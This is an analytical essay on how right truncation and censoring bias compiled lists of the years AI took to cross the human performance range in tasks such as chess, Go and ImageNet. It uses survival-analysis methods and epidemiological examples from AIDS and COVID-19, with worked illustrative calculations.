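# Selection effects and censoring in datasets of how long AI took to cross the human range

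## What is a human-range crossing time, and what has been compiled?

A human-range crossing time is the number of years AI takes, at a given task, to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the level of the best human. Chess programs took about half a century. Image classifiers took three years on one widely used test, though from a different starting point. Since about 2015, a few researchers have collected these figures, mainly to judge how long it might take to get from a machine of ordinary human ability to one better than any human. The collections are short, and nearly every task in them is one where AI has finished the crossing or came close enough for the compiler to count it. They mostly omit tasks where AI is still within the human range. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate how long patients live from a study that ends while many of them are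 still alive. Their methods, called survival analysis, offer a way to estimate how misleading a list of finished crossings is.

A *domain* is any task on which AI can be compared with people, and its *human range* runs from the performance of a human beginner to that of the best human. *Entry* is the date on which AI reaches the bottom of this range, and *completion* is the date on which it passes the top. The *crossing time* is the number of years between them. In chess, the range can be measured in Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the points between them. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest rating any human had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

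AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts entry at 1957 and completion at 2006, a crossing of about 49 years. Both dates are open to dispute. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took 1957 from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for a machine of about 800 Elo in that year. Another unsourced chart, by L. Stephen Coles, has a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the crossing at least 56 years. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's chart because he seemed more reliable and because it wanted to err towards a narrow human range. It chose 2006 for completion because the best machine rating overtook the best human one that year, with the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902 and Garry Kasparov at 2851. It did not use the better-known date of 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion,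 because the winner of one match need not be the stronger player overall. Using 1997 would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

### The AI Impacts cases

AI Impacts (2020) published five pages in October 2020 on the time AI took to cross the human range, one each for chess, Go, English draughts (checkers), the video game StarCraft and the ImageNet test of image classification. A sixth, undated page covers diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

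| Domain | Start | End | Years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | Beginner to above the best human |
| English draughts | about 1956, before 1961 at any rate | 1994 | about 38, at least 33 | Beginner to roughly level with the best human |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | Beginner to above the best human |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 | **Different end:** high professional level only |
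| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | **Different start and end:** untrained people to a trained person |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996 | 2016 | "around ten", but the dates are 20 apart | **Different start:** just below expert level |

Only chess and Go fit the definition outright, and Go took some inference. Katja Grace, who wrote three of the six pages, had to rely on informed guesses about early Go programs in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), because the programs did not play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The guesses suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so programs entered the human range sometime between those years. For the end of the crossing, Grace used AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. Three games prove little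 about relative strength, but in October DeepMind announced a version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasoned that if the May version could have won even 11 games in 100 against Ke Jie, the new one would win more than half, which makes 2017 a reasonable date. The crossing therefore took between 30 and 49 years.

Draughts comes close to fitting. Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television in February 1956, and Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team later solved the game, described it as easily able to beat novices. It is less clear when AI reached the top of the human range. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, giving Chinook the title. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) labels this "superhuman" in its table but claims in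 the text only that Chinook was close to as good as the best player. By 2007 Schaeffer's team had found a way of playing that guarantees at least a draw from the opening position. A strict reader could date the end of the crossing anywhere from 1994 to 2007, so it may have taken as much as 51 years.

The StarCraft row has the same label but weaker evidence. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates entry to the game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought it had always been possible to write a program that could beat a newcomer without the program having access to hidden information. His end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, by five games to none. AlphaStar was playing StarCraft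 II, so the row takes its start date from one game and its end date from the sequel. AI also hadn't passed the best humans by then. Ten months later, DeepMind placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of human players, not all of them, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019). On the definition used here, the entry for StarCraft should be "more than 20 years, unfinished".

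ImageNet lacks a proper top for another reason. The task is to offer five category names for a picture, at least one of which must be correct. Few people do this for pleasure, so nobody knows how well a talented and dedicated human could do. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the bottom of the range at the median of five people who tried the task informally, who got 81% correct (a 19% error rate). It set the top at the better of two practised annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. The network AlexNet passed the lower mark in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a system by Kaiming He and colleagues passed the upper one in 2015 with about 4.5%. The crossing time by these marks is three years, and a more serious human champion would have lengthened it by an unknown amount.

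The data for diabetic retinopathy leave out the lower part of the human range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with ophthalmologists on sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they catch) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes they identify as healthy). The ophthalmologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it already caught more disease than the average specialist but raised more false alarms. Google's program of late 2016 reached 97.5% and 93.4%, on a par with the eight ophthalmologists in Google's comparison. Johnson gives the interval as about ten years, which looks like a mistake, since the two dates are twenty years apart. Either way, the interval covers only the last stretch below expert level, because the comparison includes no beginners.

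These differences affect any estimate of a typical crossing time. If the bounds are treated as exact, the median of the six durations is 25 years, whether retinopathy counts as 10 or 20 years. The median is 38 years for the three rows that run from a beginner to roughly the best human, all of which are board games.

### Two lists with unfinished cases

AI Impacts had drawn up a looser list about five years earlier, which Grace described as new in January 2015. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* limits its claim to "domains where we have observed human-level performance in machines". It says improvement across the range of human abilities in those domains has been rather gradual, and gives five cases.

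Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800 Elo, according to Coles's chart, though the last part of the chart is a projection because Coles apparently drew it before 1993. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the range. In draughts, about forty years separated Chinook from a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur. In the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, AI took only two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to past the best champion, whom IBM's Watson surpassed in 2011. AI Impacts had no data on *Jeopardy!* beginners, but guessed that the distance from beginner to champion was at least four times the distance within champion level, so it estimated a decade or more for the whole crossing.

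The remaining case, robots handling physical objects, does not meet the condition. AI Impacts, which had not looked into it much, placed robots in the fumbling and slow part of the human range on some tasks, with nobody expecting them to reach normal human ability soon. It cited an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that in twenty years robotic grasping had covered less than one percent of the distance to human level. AI Impacts still concluded that in all these skills the move from low to top human performance appears to take decades. That conclusion is a measurement for chess, but for *Jeopardy!* it depends on a guess about the part nobody recorded, and for robots it can only mean that the crossing was already slow and had no end in sight. AI Impacts acknowledged that most of its examples, and the best understood ones, were board games.

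Robotic manipulation did not become one of the cases with dated crossings. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index last changed in October 2022, links to the old survey and to separate pages on chess, retinopathy, Go, draughts and StarCraft. There is little to put on a page whose title begins "Time for AI to cross" if AI has not crossed the human range for that task.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project by Ellis, took up a research prompt from AI Impacts that restricted the question to "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans". Two of Ellis's five tasks did not qualify. Text summarisation had reached average human level in 2019, fourteen years after beginner level, but had not gone beyond it. For human-like dexterity, the table lists a first attempt before 1972 and gives the date of beginner level as "unknown". Making static visual art, another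 of the five, counts as superhuman seven years after an above-average start, but only with a human still involved.

Ellis's two clearer cases show how the choice of endpoints affects the crossing time. For limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, Ellis gives 18 years, from a 1997 program that played better than average to the practically unbeatable Cepheus in 2015. But Ellis also judges that ORAC, a program that played at the 1984 World Series of Poker, was probably better than a first-time player. If so, the crossing took at least 31 years, although nobody officially documented ORAC's strength. For ImageNet, Ellis dates the crossing to 2013 to 2017, while AI Impacts dates it to 2012 to 2015. Ellis's table treats a human error rate of 5.1% as average performance and AI Impacts treats the same rate as the top of the human range, so the systems of 2015 count as average in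 one and superhuman in the other.

### What the lists are for

The lists are part of a disagreement about how wide the human range is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the range seems wide to people only because they deal only with each other. He drew a line of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, and the last two almost touching. He reasoned that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ only by minor adjustments to the same design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the same view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If the effort of building a mind is proportional to distance along that line, AI should go from dull to brilliant almost at once. Scott Alexander illustrated the idea in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling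 Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), writing that, for all anyone knows, AI could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argued from past cases that general AI should take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. Chess AI spent about four decades beating better and better players, Go looked similar, and backgammon took about two decades. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the human range. Grace knew of fewer clear cases that took years rather than decades, and the most salient were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. She argued that a system combining many narrow skills, each improving slowly and at a different time, would probably not jump in overall ability. She also saw no clear reason why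 a more general method should progress faster than narrow ones.

Grace herself cautioned that the games are similar enough as problems that all of them could be exceptions. She also noted that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware, whereas her very rough calculation for humans gave about 300 points per doubling of brain size. An AI that worked more like a brain might therefore cross the human range much faster than any chess program did.

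Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, but he changed his reading of the evidence. He had used Go as an example of a sudden leap, because as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. In 1997, though, the best program needed a large handicap to beat an eleven-year-old, so programs took about twenty years to get from that level to Lee Sedol's. He now wrote on Slate Star Codex that computers had taken decades to cross the human range "in field after field". He also had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

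Others doubt that crossing times bear on the question. A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that a chess champion differs from a beginner largely in training, so the width of the human range in chess may be a poor guide to its width in general intelligence. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review of a computer model of AI progress, objects more broadly to evidence from single domains. AI has crossed the whole human range in some domains and hardly begun in others, and the reviewer thinks this spread is what matters for automating work as a whole. Crossing times can also cover skill levels with no economic value. That is true of most of the human range in Go, since only the very best players earn a living from it.

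I don't need to settle that dispute before asking about the sample, because either way Grace's argument depends on its first premise, that AI *generally* crosses human ranges slowly.

 A claim about domains in general depends on which domains the compilers counted.

### Censoring, truncation, survival and hazard

Grace and Alexander both cited unfinished crossings in their prose, but these have no obvious place in a table of durations because they have no end date. Survival analysis has terms for this kind of missing data.

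*Right censoring* means that a domain is in the dataset but AI has not finished crossing the human range, so only a lower bound on the crossing time is available. Go was right-censored in January 2015. AI had entered the human range before 1987 but had not yet passed the best players, so an observer could record only "more than 28 years". Statisticians call a domain *at risk* while AI has entered the range but not finished crossing it, and the domain is still under observation. The 2020 table also gives a lower bound for Go, more than 30 years, but by then the end date was settled and the uncertainty was in the entry date, which was somewhere between 1968 and 1987. A date known only to lie between two bounds is *interval-censored*.

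*Right truncation* loses more information than censoring, which at least leaves a lower bound. A truncated domain is missing from the dataset altogether because its crossing was unfinished when the compiler made the list, so a reader of the table cannot tell how many such domains there are. Machine translation is a likely example. Grace saw it moving through the human range in 2015, yet it has no row among the AI Impacts cases. (It may instead be absent because nobody got round to adding it, which would be a different kind of selection.) The time a domain has to finish crossing is its *observation window*, the years between its entry into the human range and the closing of the dataset. With a closing date of 2020, the window was 63 years for chess and eight for ImageNet.

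The *survival function* gives the share of domains whose crossing is still unfinished a given number of years after entry. If T is the crossing time of a domain picked at random, then

S(t) = Pr(T > t).

The term "survival" comes from medicine. Here, a domain survives until AI finishes crossing its human range, so a high curve means slow AI. By AI Impacts' dates, chess still survives at 40 years but not at 50. The median crossing time is the t at which S(t) falls to one half. If AI never crosses some domains, the curve levels off above zero.

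The *hazard* is the rate at which domains still at risk complete their crossing, per domain per year. In symbols, for a very short stretch of time d,

h(t) = Pr(t < T ≤ t + d, given T > t) / d.

The condition "given T > t" limits the hazard at t to tasks that were still crossing the human range t years after entry. The calculation at 28 years therefore includes Go, which was still unfinished then, but not ImageNet, which had finished at three. Hazard and survival carry the same information, since S(t) equals e raised to the power of minus the integral of the hazard from entry to t.

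Suppose, for illustration, that every domain had a constant hazard of 0.03, or roughly a 3% chance of completing the crossing in each year. Half of all crossings would take more than 23 years. About 9% would finish within three years, as on ImageNet, and about 23% would last longer than the 49 years of chess. Durations as different as those of ImageNet and chess could therefore arise by luck alone, even if the domains did not differ.

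## Why does a list of finished crossings make them look short and ever shorter?

A list of finished crossings would not show the full spread of how long crossings take, because it would leave out those still under way. A list that closed in 2020 would include ImageNet, where the crossing began in 2012 and took three years, but it would miss a crossing that began in the same year and took fifteen.

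Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) considers a sample of people who had all died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died in less than five. In this sample, the average time from symptoms to death is therefore shorter for people who fell ill later, even if the disease killed no faster. A table of finished crossings has the same structure, where entering the human range corresponds to the first symptoms and completing the crossing corresponds to death.

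### How far the average falls short

Let T be a domain's crossing time and w its observation window. The domain gets onto a finished-only list if T is at most w, so the average of the listed durations estimates

E[T | T ≤ w],

the mean of those crossings that fit inside the window. The quantity a reader usually wants is E[T], the mean of all crossings. To compare the two, split the crossings into those that finish in time, a share F(w) = Pr(T ≤ w), and those that do not, a share S(w):

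E[T] = F(w) × E[T | T ≤ w] + S(w) × E[T | T > w].

The mean of the finished group is at most w and the mean of the unfinished group is more than w. The overall mean lies between them, so the listed mean cannot exceed the true one. Rearranging gives the size of the gap:

E[T] − E[T | T ≤ w] = S(w) × (E[T | T > w] − E[T | T ≤ w]).

The shortfall is the share of crossings that are missing, multiplied by how much longer the missing ones take on average than the listed ones. This holds for any distribution with a finite mean. A list can therefore include nearly every domain and still have a badly wrong average if the few missing crossings are long enough.

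The constant hazard gives the simplest worked case. If the hazard is 1/m per year, crossing times follow an exponential distribution with mean m, and

E[T | T ≤ w] = [m − (m + w)e^(−w/m)] / [1 − e^(−w/m)] = m − w/(e^(w/m) − 1).

*An imputation-based approach for parameter estimation in the presence of ambiguous censoring* (2011), a paper on industrial supply chains, uses the same relation to derive the true mean from the observed mean.

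### Three cohorts with the same true crossing time

Suppose the true mean crossing time is 30 years in every domain, regardless of when AI entered it, and a compiler lists all the crossings finished by 2026. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimated from real domains.

| Year of entry | Window | Finished by 2026 | Mean of the listed crossings | Eventual mean of the missing ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
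| 1960 | 66 years | 89% | 21.8 years | 96 years |
| 1990 | 36 years | 70% | 14.5 years | 66 years |
| 2010 | 16 years | 41% | 7.3 years | 46 years |

The listed mean falls from 21.8 years to 7.3, which looks like a threefold speed-up, although AI crosses the domains of 2010 no faster than those of 1960. The rows differ only in how long the compiler could wait. A domain from 1960 could take 60 years and still get onto the list, whereas one from 2010 had to finish within 16. The listed medians also fall, from 17.6 years to 12.9 and then 6.9, although the true median is 20.8 years in every cohort.

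Someone compiling the list earlier would have found the same acceleration at a different date. In 1976, crossings in the 1960 domains had had 16 years to finish, so the finished ones would have averaged 7.3 years, the same as in the 2010 domains in 2026. Each group of domains looks fast at first because its slower crossings haven't finished yet. By 2046, enough of them will have finished to raise the 2010 group's average to 14.5 years.

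For recent domains, the listed mean depends mostly on the window. When the window w is short compared with the true mean m, the formula gives roughly w/2, because completions are spread nearly evenly over the window. With a 16-year window, the listed mean is 6.6 years if the true mean is 15, 7.3 if it is 30 and 7.8 if it is 100. A listed mean of about seven years is therefore little help in estimating how long such domains take.

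The list can even make crossings look faster when they are getting slower. Suppose the true mean is 20 years for crossings that began in 1960, 30 for those that began in 1990 and 60 for those that began in 2010. The finished crossings then average about 17.5, 14.5 and 7.6 years, so the average in the list falls by more than half while the true mean triples.

If AI entered 100 domains in each of the three years, a list that ignored the entry dates would contain 200 crossings with an average of 16 years, little more than half the true mean. The 100 missing domains would eventually average 58 years. The listed average falls further if the number of entries grows over time, because more of the domains are then recent. With 50 entries in 1960, 100 in 1990 and 200 in 2010, it drops to 13 years. Vekaria, Overton and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, describe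 the same effect in an epidemic, where exponential growth makes a large share of the cases new, and new cases are counted only if the hospital stay was short. They add that late in an outbreak, truncation may hardly change the overall average but still distort a comparison between early and recent patients. Likewise, a list of mostly old domains could have a roughly accurate average but a misleading trend.

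### The same pattern in real data

False trends of this kind also appear outside AI. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, examined records of people who died at 105 or older. In the data for France and for England and Wales, the highest age at death falls from one birth year to the next because the records stop at a fixed date, though the pattern could be misread as a falling limit on human life. The French data stop on 31 December 2017, so nobody born in 1910 could appear with an age at death of 108 or more. The database included only the dead, so it left out anyone born that year who was still alive when collection stopped.

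Truncation can also lower the average by a large amount. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* uses 65 cases in Wuhan up to 20 January 2020 to estimate the incubation period of COVID-19, the time from infection to symptoms. The mean is 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. The corrected method gives 4.84 days on a larger set of 162 cases that runs to 9 February, so the early correction was probably about right and the raw figure about a quarter too low.

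The crossings in the AI Impacts dataset, which closed in October 2020, also get shorter as the entry dates get later, from about 49 years for chess to three for ImageNet. This does not by itself show acceleration, because crossings that began later had less time to finish before the dataset closed. One that began in the 1990s could not have taken 38 years, as draughts did, and still finished by 2020, and one that began in 2012 could not have taken even half of StarCraft's 20 years.

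Even if the true mean stayed at 30 years, the list would show a similar slope. For the windows these domains had, the formula gives mean listed durations of about 21 years for chess and draughts, 14 for Go, 10 for retinopathy and StarCraft, and 4 for ImageNet. But most of the real durations are well above those figures. Five of the six domains took more than half of their window, and under a constant hazard each has a less than even chance of doing that. With only six domains, this may be luck, or compilers may pick games whose champions have recently lost after a long contest. Such selection by fame can raise the average while truncation lowers it. Truncation could therefore explain the downward slope in the AI Impacts cases, but it may not be the only thing that shaped them.

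The window ends when the compiler stops collecting, even if the list is read years later. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) notes that truncation is mainly a problem for analyses made during an epidemic, but can also affect retrospective data if surveillance ended too soon. Similarly, anyone who uses the 2020 cases in 2026 has no data on crossings that finished in the six years between. ImageNet's row still represents a 2012 cohort that had eight years to finish, so any crossing from that cohort that finished in 2023 is missing.

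### When the bias is small and when it grows

Truncation lowers the listed mean only slightly if windows are much longer than crossings. With a true mean of five years, a 36-year window gives a listed mean of 4.97 years, and even a 16-year window gives 4.3. With a true mean of 30 years, the window has to be about 150 years long before the listed mean is within a year of the true one. No domain of AI has a window that long. AI Impacts dates the first attempt at draughts to 1951. A domain that AI entered that year would have a 75-year window in 2026 and, with a true mean of 30 years, a listed mean of 23.3. So if crossings take decades on average, the history of computing is too short for a list of finished crossings to show that average accurately.

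The bias also disappears if crossing times barely vary, because the list then includes either nearly all the domains that started in a given year or almost none, rather than only the fast ones. If every domain took between 28 and 32 years, a list compiled in 2026 would include all the domains that started in 1960 and 1990, with the correct mean of 30 years, and none that started in 2010. The compiler would see that recent domains were missing but would have no reason to suspect a speed-up.

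The next table shows how much the mixture of short and long crossings matters by keeping the true mean at 30 years and changing the spread. The first row assumes that AI crosses each domain in four successive stages, each with a constant hazard and a mean of 7.5 years. A very quick crossing then requires four short stages in a row, and the standard deviation is 15 years, half of what it is when the whole crossing has a constant hazard. The last row uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the crossing time follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1.5. Half of its crossings take less than ten years, but about 6% take more than a century. These figures are also illustrations, and the numbers in brackets are the share of crossings that have finished.

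| Spread of crossing times (true mean 30 years) | Entered 1960 | Entered 1990 | Entered 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 28.8 (98%) | 22.3 (71%) | 11.7 (17%) |
| Constant hazard | 21.8 (89%) | 14.5 (70%) | 7.3 (41%) |
| Log-normal | 13.7 (90%) | 9.8 (81%) | 5.8 (63%) |

In the 1960 cohort, the constant-hazard and log-normal lists are almost equally complete, at 89% and 90%, but the log-normal list's mean is eight years lower. This is because the missing crossings would eventually average about 175 years under the log-normal distribution, compared with 96 under the constant hazard. A compiler in the log-normal case could therefore find nine out of ten domains and still report a mean less than half the true one.

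The heavier tail makes the listed mean more biased in every cohort, but it doesn't make the false trend steeper. From 1960 to 2010 the listed mean falls by a factor of 2.4 in the log-normal case, compared with 3 under the constant hazard and about 2.5 with four stages. Under a milder log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the listed mean is 20.4 years for the 1960 cohort, below the constant-hazard figure, but 8.7 years for the 2010 cohort, above it, because fewer crossings take only a year or two. The size of the bias therefore depends a good deal on the spread of crossing times, which nobody knows for AI domains.

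### Which claims the bias weakens

This bias gives some support to the claim that crossings usually take decades, which AI Impacts drew from its older survey. If the finished crossings on a list average decades, and truncation is the list's only fault, then crossings in general average at least as long. The claim is conservative in that sense. But truncation is not the only fault, and a list of famous board games may overstate the typical duration for other reasons. The inequality also applies only to the average, so many crossings could still be fast. Under the constant hazard with a mean of 30 years, 41% finish within 16 years.

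The opposite claim, that crossings have become short, is more doubtful. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces figures from the International AI Safety Report by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) to show how fast models now improve. According to the captions, models quickly went from performing poorly on recent benchmarks to surpassing human experts. On one set of PhD-level science questions, accuracy rose from 33% (near-random, according to the caption) to an expert level of 70% within 15 months.

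The 15 months describe what happened on one test, and truncation gives no reason to doubt them. It becomes a problem when someone compares that test with chess and concludes that AI now crosses the human range faster. If AI entered a domain three years ago, any finished crossing there took at most three years. A list of finished crossings from recently entered domains will therefore contain only fast ones, whether or not AI has sped up. Supporting the general claim would also require knowing how many domains AI entered at about the same time and has not finished crossing.

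Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, come closer to such a count, though for a different event. They examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and classed a benchmark as saturated if the five best models scored too closely to tell apart and were near the highest observed score. They deliberately left human performance out of the definition, so AI may not have passed the best humans on a saturated benchmark. They found strong saturation in 29 of the 60. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but the trend was not statistically significant.

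The dataset includes unsaturated benchmarks, so a reader can see that most of the young ones had not saturated. A list of only the 29 saturated benchmarks would have hidden this, because the only young benchmarks on it would have been those that saturated within two years.

The small difference between young and old benchmarks is harder to interpret. If all benchmarks had the same constant hazard, and 42.9% saturated within two years, at least three quarters should be saturated after five, well above the observed 54.5%. Newer benchmarks may really saturate faster. But Akhtar and colleagues also required up-to-date leaderboard data, and they kept benchmarks found in developers' reports only if at least five reports from 2022 to 2025 had used them. An old benchmark that saturated early and fell out of use would probably have failed those conditions, which would lower the saturated share among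 old benchmarks and barely change it among young ones.

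## Can the bias be removed using finished crossings alone?

Some of the bias can be removed using finished crossings alone. A list of them shows when AI entered each domain, so a reader can work out how long each crossing could have lasted and still made the list. Statisticians use that information to correct for truncation. Seaman and colleagues recount that statisticians developed much of the method in the 1980s and early 1990s to study HIV and AIDS, where doctors wanted to know, among other things, how long infected people stayed well.

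### AIDS after blood transfusions

The incubation period of AIDS is the time from infection with HIV to diagnosis. Few patients knew when they had caught the virus, but if it came from donated blood, the infection could be dated to the transfusion. *Acquired immunodeficiency syndrome (AIDS) associated with transfusions* (1984) describes 18 patients who had received blood in the five years before they fell ill. The gap between transfusion and diagnosis ranged from 15 to 57 months, with a median of 27.5.

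Later estimates of the incubation period were much longer. The 18 patients had to be ill by August 1983, and the five-year limit excluded any longer gap between infection and illness. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues noted in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period* (1986) that doctors could date these infections firmly but might not have followed patients for long enough. Infected people who were still well were missing from the records, and nobody knew how many there were.

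The estimates rose as statisticians allowed for these missing patients. *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion* (Medley, Anderson and Cox, 1987) cites a recent statistical estimate of 4.5 years for the mean, with wide confidence limits, and a rougher one of 15 years. Its own analysis gave means of 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59, 5.50 years for older people and 1.97 years for younger children. The median for the 5 to 59 group was about three and a half times that of the 18 early patients, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

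These estimates came from records kept by the US Centers for Disease Control. According to *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021), the records held 494 cases diagnosed before July 1986, of which 295 had consistent data and a transfusion that could account for the infection. *Semiparametric tail-index estimation for randomly right-truncated heavy-tailed data* (2021) describes a subset of 258 adults, with infection dates counted from April 1978. Even someone infected that month would appear in the records only if diagnosed within about eight years. Medley's analysis put the median incubation period for the middle age group at 7.97 years, so by that estimate nearly half of the group's incubation periods were too long to be recorded.

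The records also lacked some short incubation periods, because doctors would not have classified a transfusion case correctly before 1982. Someone infected in 1978 who fell ill within three years, for example, was missing. A list of AI crossings has the same gap if its compilers overlook tasks at which machines overtook people long ago. This removes short crossings, which partly offsets the loss of long ones.

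### Working backwards from the longest crossing

Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival data, with application to AIDS*, showed how much a statistician can learn from such records without assuming a shape for the distribution. Their method analyzes the data in reverse time.

For domains with windows of at least 20 years, a finished-only list can show what fraction of the crossings that took *at most* 20 years took exactly 20. All of those crossings are on the list because they finished within their windows. The list cannot supply the ordinary hazard at 20 years, because some of the domains still at risk then are missing.

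The calculation starts with the longest crossing time on the list and works down. At each observed duration t:

1. Count the domains with T ≤ t ≤ w, where T is the crossing time and w the window. Call this number M(t). These domains form the comparison set.
2. Count how many of them took exactly t. Call this number D(t).
3. Divide. D(t)/M(t) estimates the probability that a crossing took t years, given that it took no more than t.
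4. Subtract the result from one, which gives the share of those crossings that were shorter than t, and multiply by the shares already found for longer durations.

In symbols, the estimated share of crossings that take at most t years is

F̂(t) = product of [1 − D(u)/M(u)] over all observed durations u longer than t.

This is a share of only those crossings short enough to fit inside the longest window. The condition t ≤ w excludes domains that AI entered too recently for a crossing of t years to have finished. Including them would bring back the original bias.

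The invented domains from the previous section show the method working. AI enters 100 domains in each of 1960, 1990 and 2010, the true mean crossing time is always 30 years, and the list closes in 2026. Rounded to whole domains, the list looks like this:

| Year of entry | Up to 16 years | 16 to 36 years | 36 to 66 years | Total listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 41 | 29 | 19 | 89 |
| 1990 | 41 | 29 | Too long for the window | 70 |
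| 2010 | 41 | Too long for the window | Too long for the window | 41 |

Of the 200 listed crossings, 123 (62%) took no more than 16 years, but the true share is 41%. The correction starts with the longest band, crossings of more than 36 years. Only the 1960 domains could have produced crossings that long, and 70 of their 89 crossings (79%) were shorter. For the middle band, the 1990 domains can be included too. Together, the two groups had 140 crossings of up to 36 years, and 82 of these (59%) took no more than 16. Multiplying 79% by 59% gives a corrected share of 46%.

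The correction removes about three quarters of the error. The remaining five percentage points come from the 11 domains of 1960 whose crossings will take more than 66 years. Those domains are not on the list of finished crossings, so rearranging the list cannot recover them.

All this assumes that crossing times have the same distribution regardless of when AI entered the domain. The method uses old domains to infer how often recent ones will turn out to be slow, so it overcorrects if AI now crosses the human range faster. AIDS researchers had a similar problem. In *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991), the estimated median incubation time for adults ranged from 6.5 to 11 years, depending partly on whether the data ended with diagnoses from 1987 or 1988. One proposed explanation was that more infected people were receiving treatment before they developed AIDS, so incubation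 was getting longer.

### Four crossings are too few

Four of the AI Impacts rows have dates that allow an illustrative trial, though not a serious estimate, if we treat the bounds as exact and ignore the differences in endpoints. Chess has a crossing time of 49 years and, with the list closed in 2020, a window of 63 years. The corresponding figures are 38 and 64 for draughts, 30 and 33 for Go, and 3 and 8 for ImageNet.

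| Duration t | Comparison set | Share that took exactly t | Share left for shorter crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 years | Chess, draughts | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 38 years | Draughts | 1 | 0 |
| 30 years | Go | 1 | 0 |
| 3 years | ImageNet | 1 | 0 |

The result is that half of all crossings take 38 years and half take 49, but two of the four crossings on the list took less than 38 years.

The problem starts at 38 years, where the comparison set contains only draughts. Chess is excluded because it took longer than 38 years, and Go and ImageNet are excluded because their windows were shorter than that. Since draughts took exactly 38 years, the estimated chance of a shorter crossing is zero, and every later step multiplies by that zero.

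The estimator gives this absurd answer because the data include no domain that had plenty of time and finished early, and it can estimate how common quick crossings are only from such domains. Of the four domains, AI entered only chess and draughts early enough for a 38-year crossing to finish by 2020, and both took at least that long. Go and ImageNet were quicker, but neither would be on the list if its crossing had been slow.

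One such example would greatly change the answer. Suppose AI had entered a fifth domain in 1960 and crossed it in ten years. It would join the comparison sets at 49, 38 and 30 years, and the estimated share of crossings shorter than 38 years would rise from zero to one third. The StarCraft and retinopathy rows don't help, even if we ignore their mismatched endpoints, because their windows were only 22 and 24 years.

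A small change in one date has a similar effect. AI Impacts is confident only that draughts programs reached beginner level before 1961. A start date of 1961 makes the draughts crossing 33 years long, which just fits inside Go's window, so Go joins the comparison set. The estimator then assigns half of all crossings to 49 years, a quarter to 33 and a quarter to 30. A start date of 1960 makes the draughts crossing 34 years long, so Go drops out and the share at 30 years returns to zero. ImageNet's share is zero throughout.

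Seaman and colleagues warn about this weakness in larger samples. Only the cases with the longest windows contribute to the first factor, and that factor multiplies everything after it, so a few old cases can make the whole curve unreliable. In their sample of 304 people who died of COVID-19, only two had the longest window, which was 64 days. The researchers therefore estimated the distribution of delays only up to 31 days, where at least 20 people had a long enough window.

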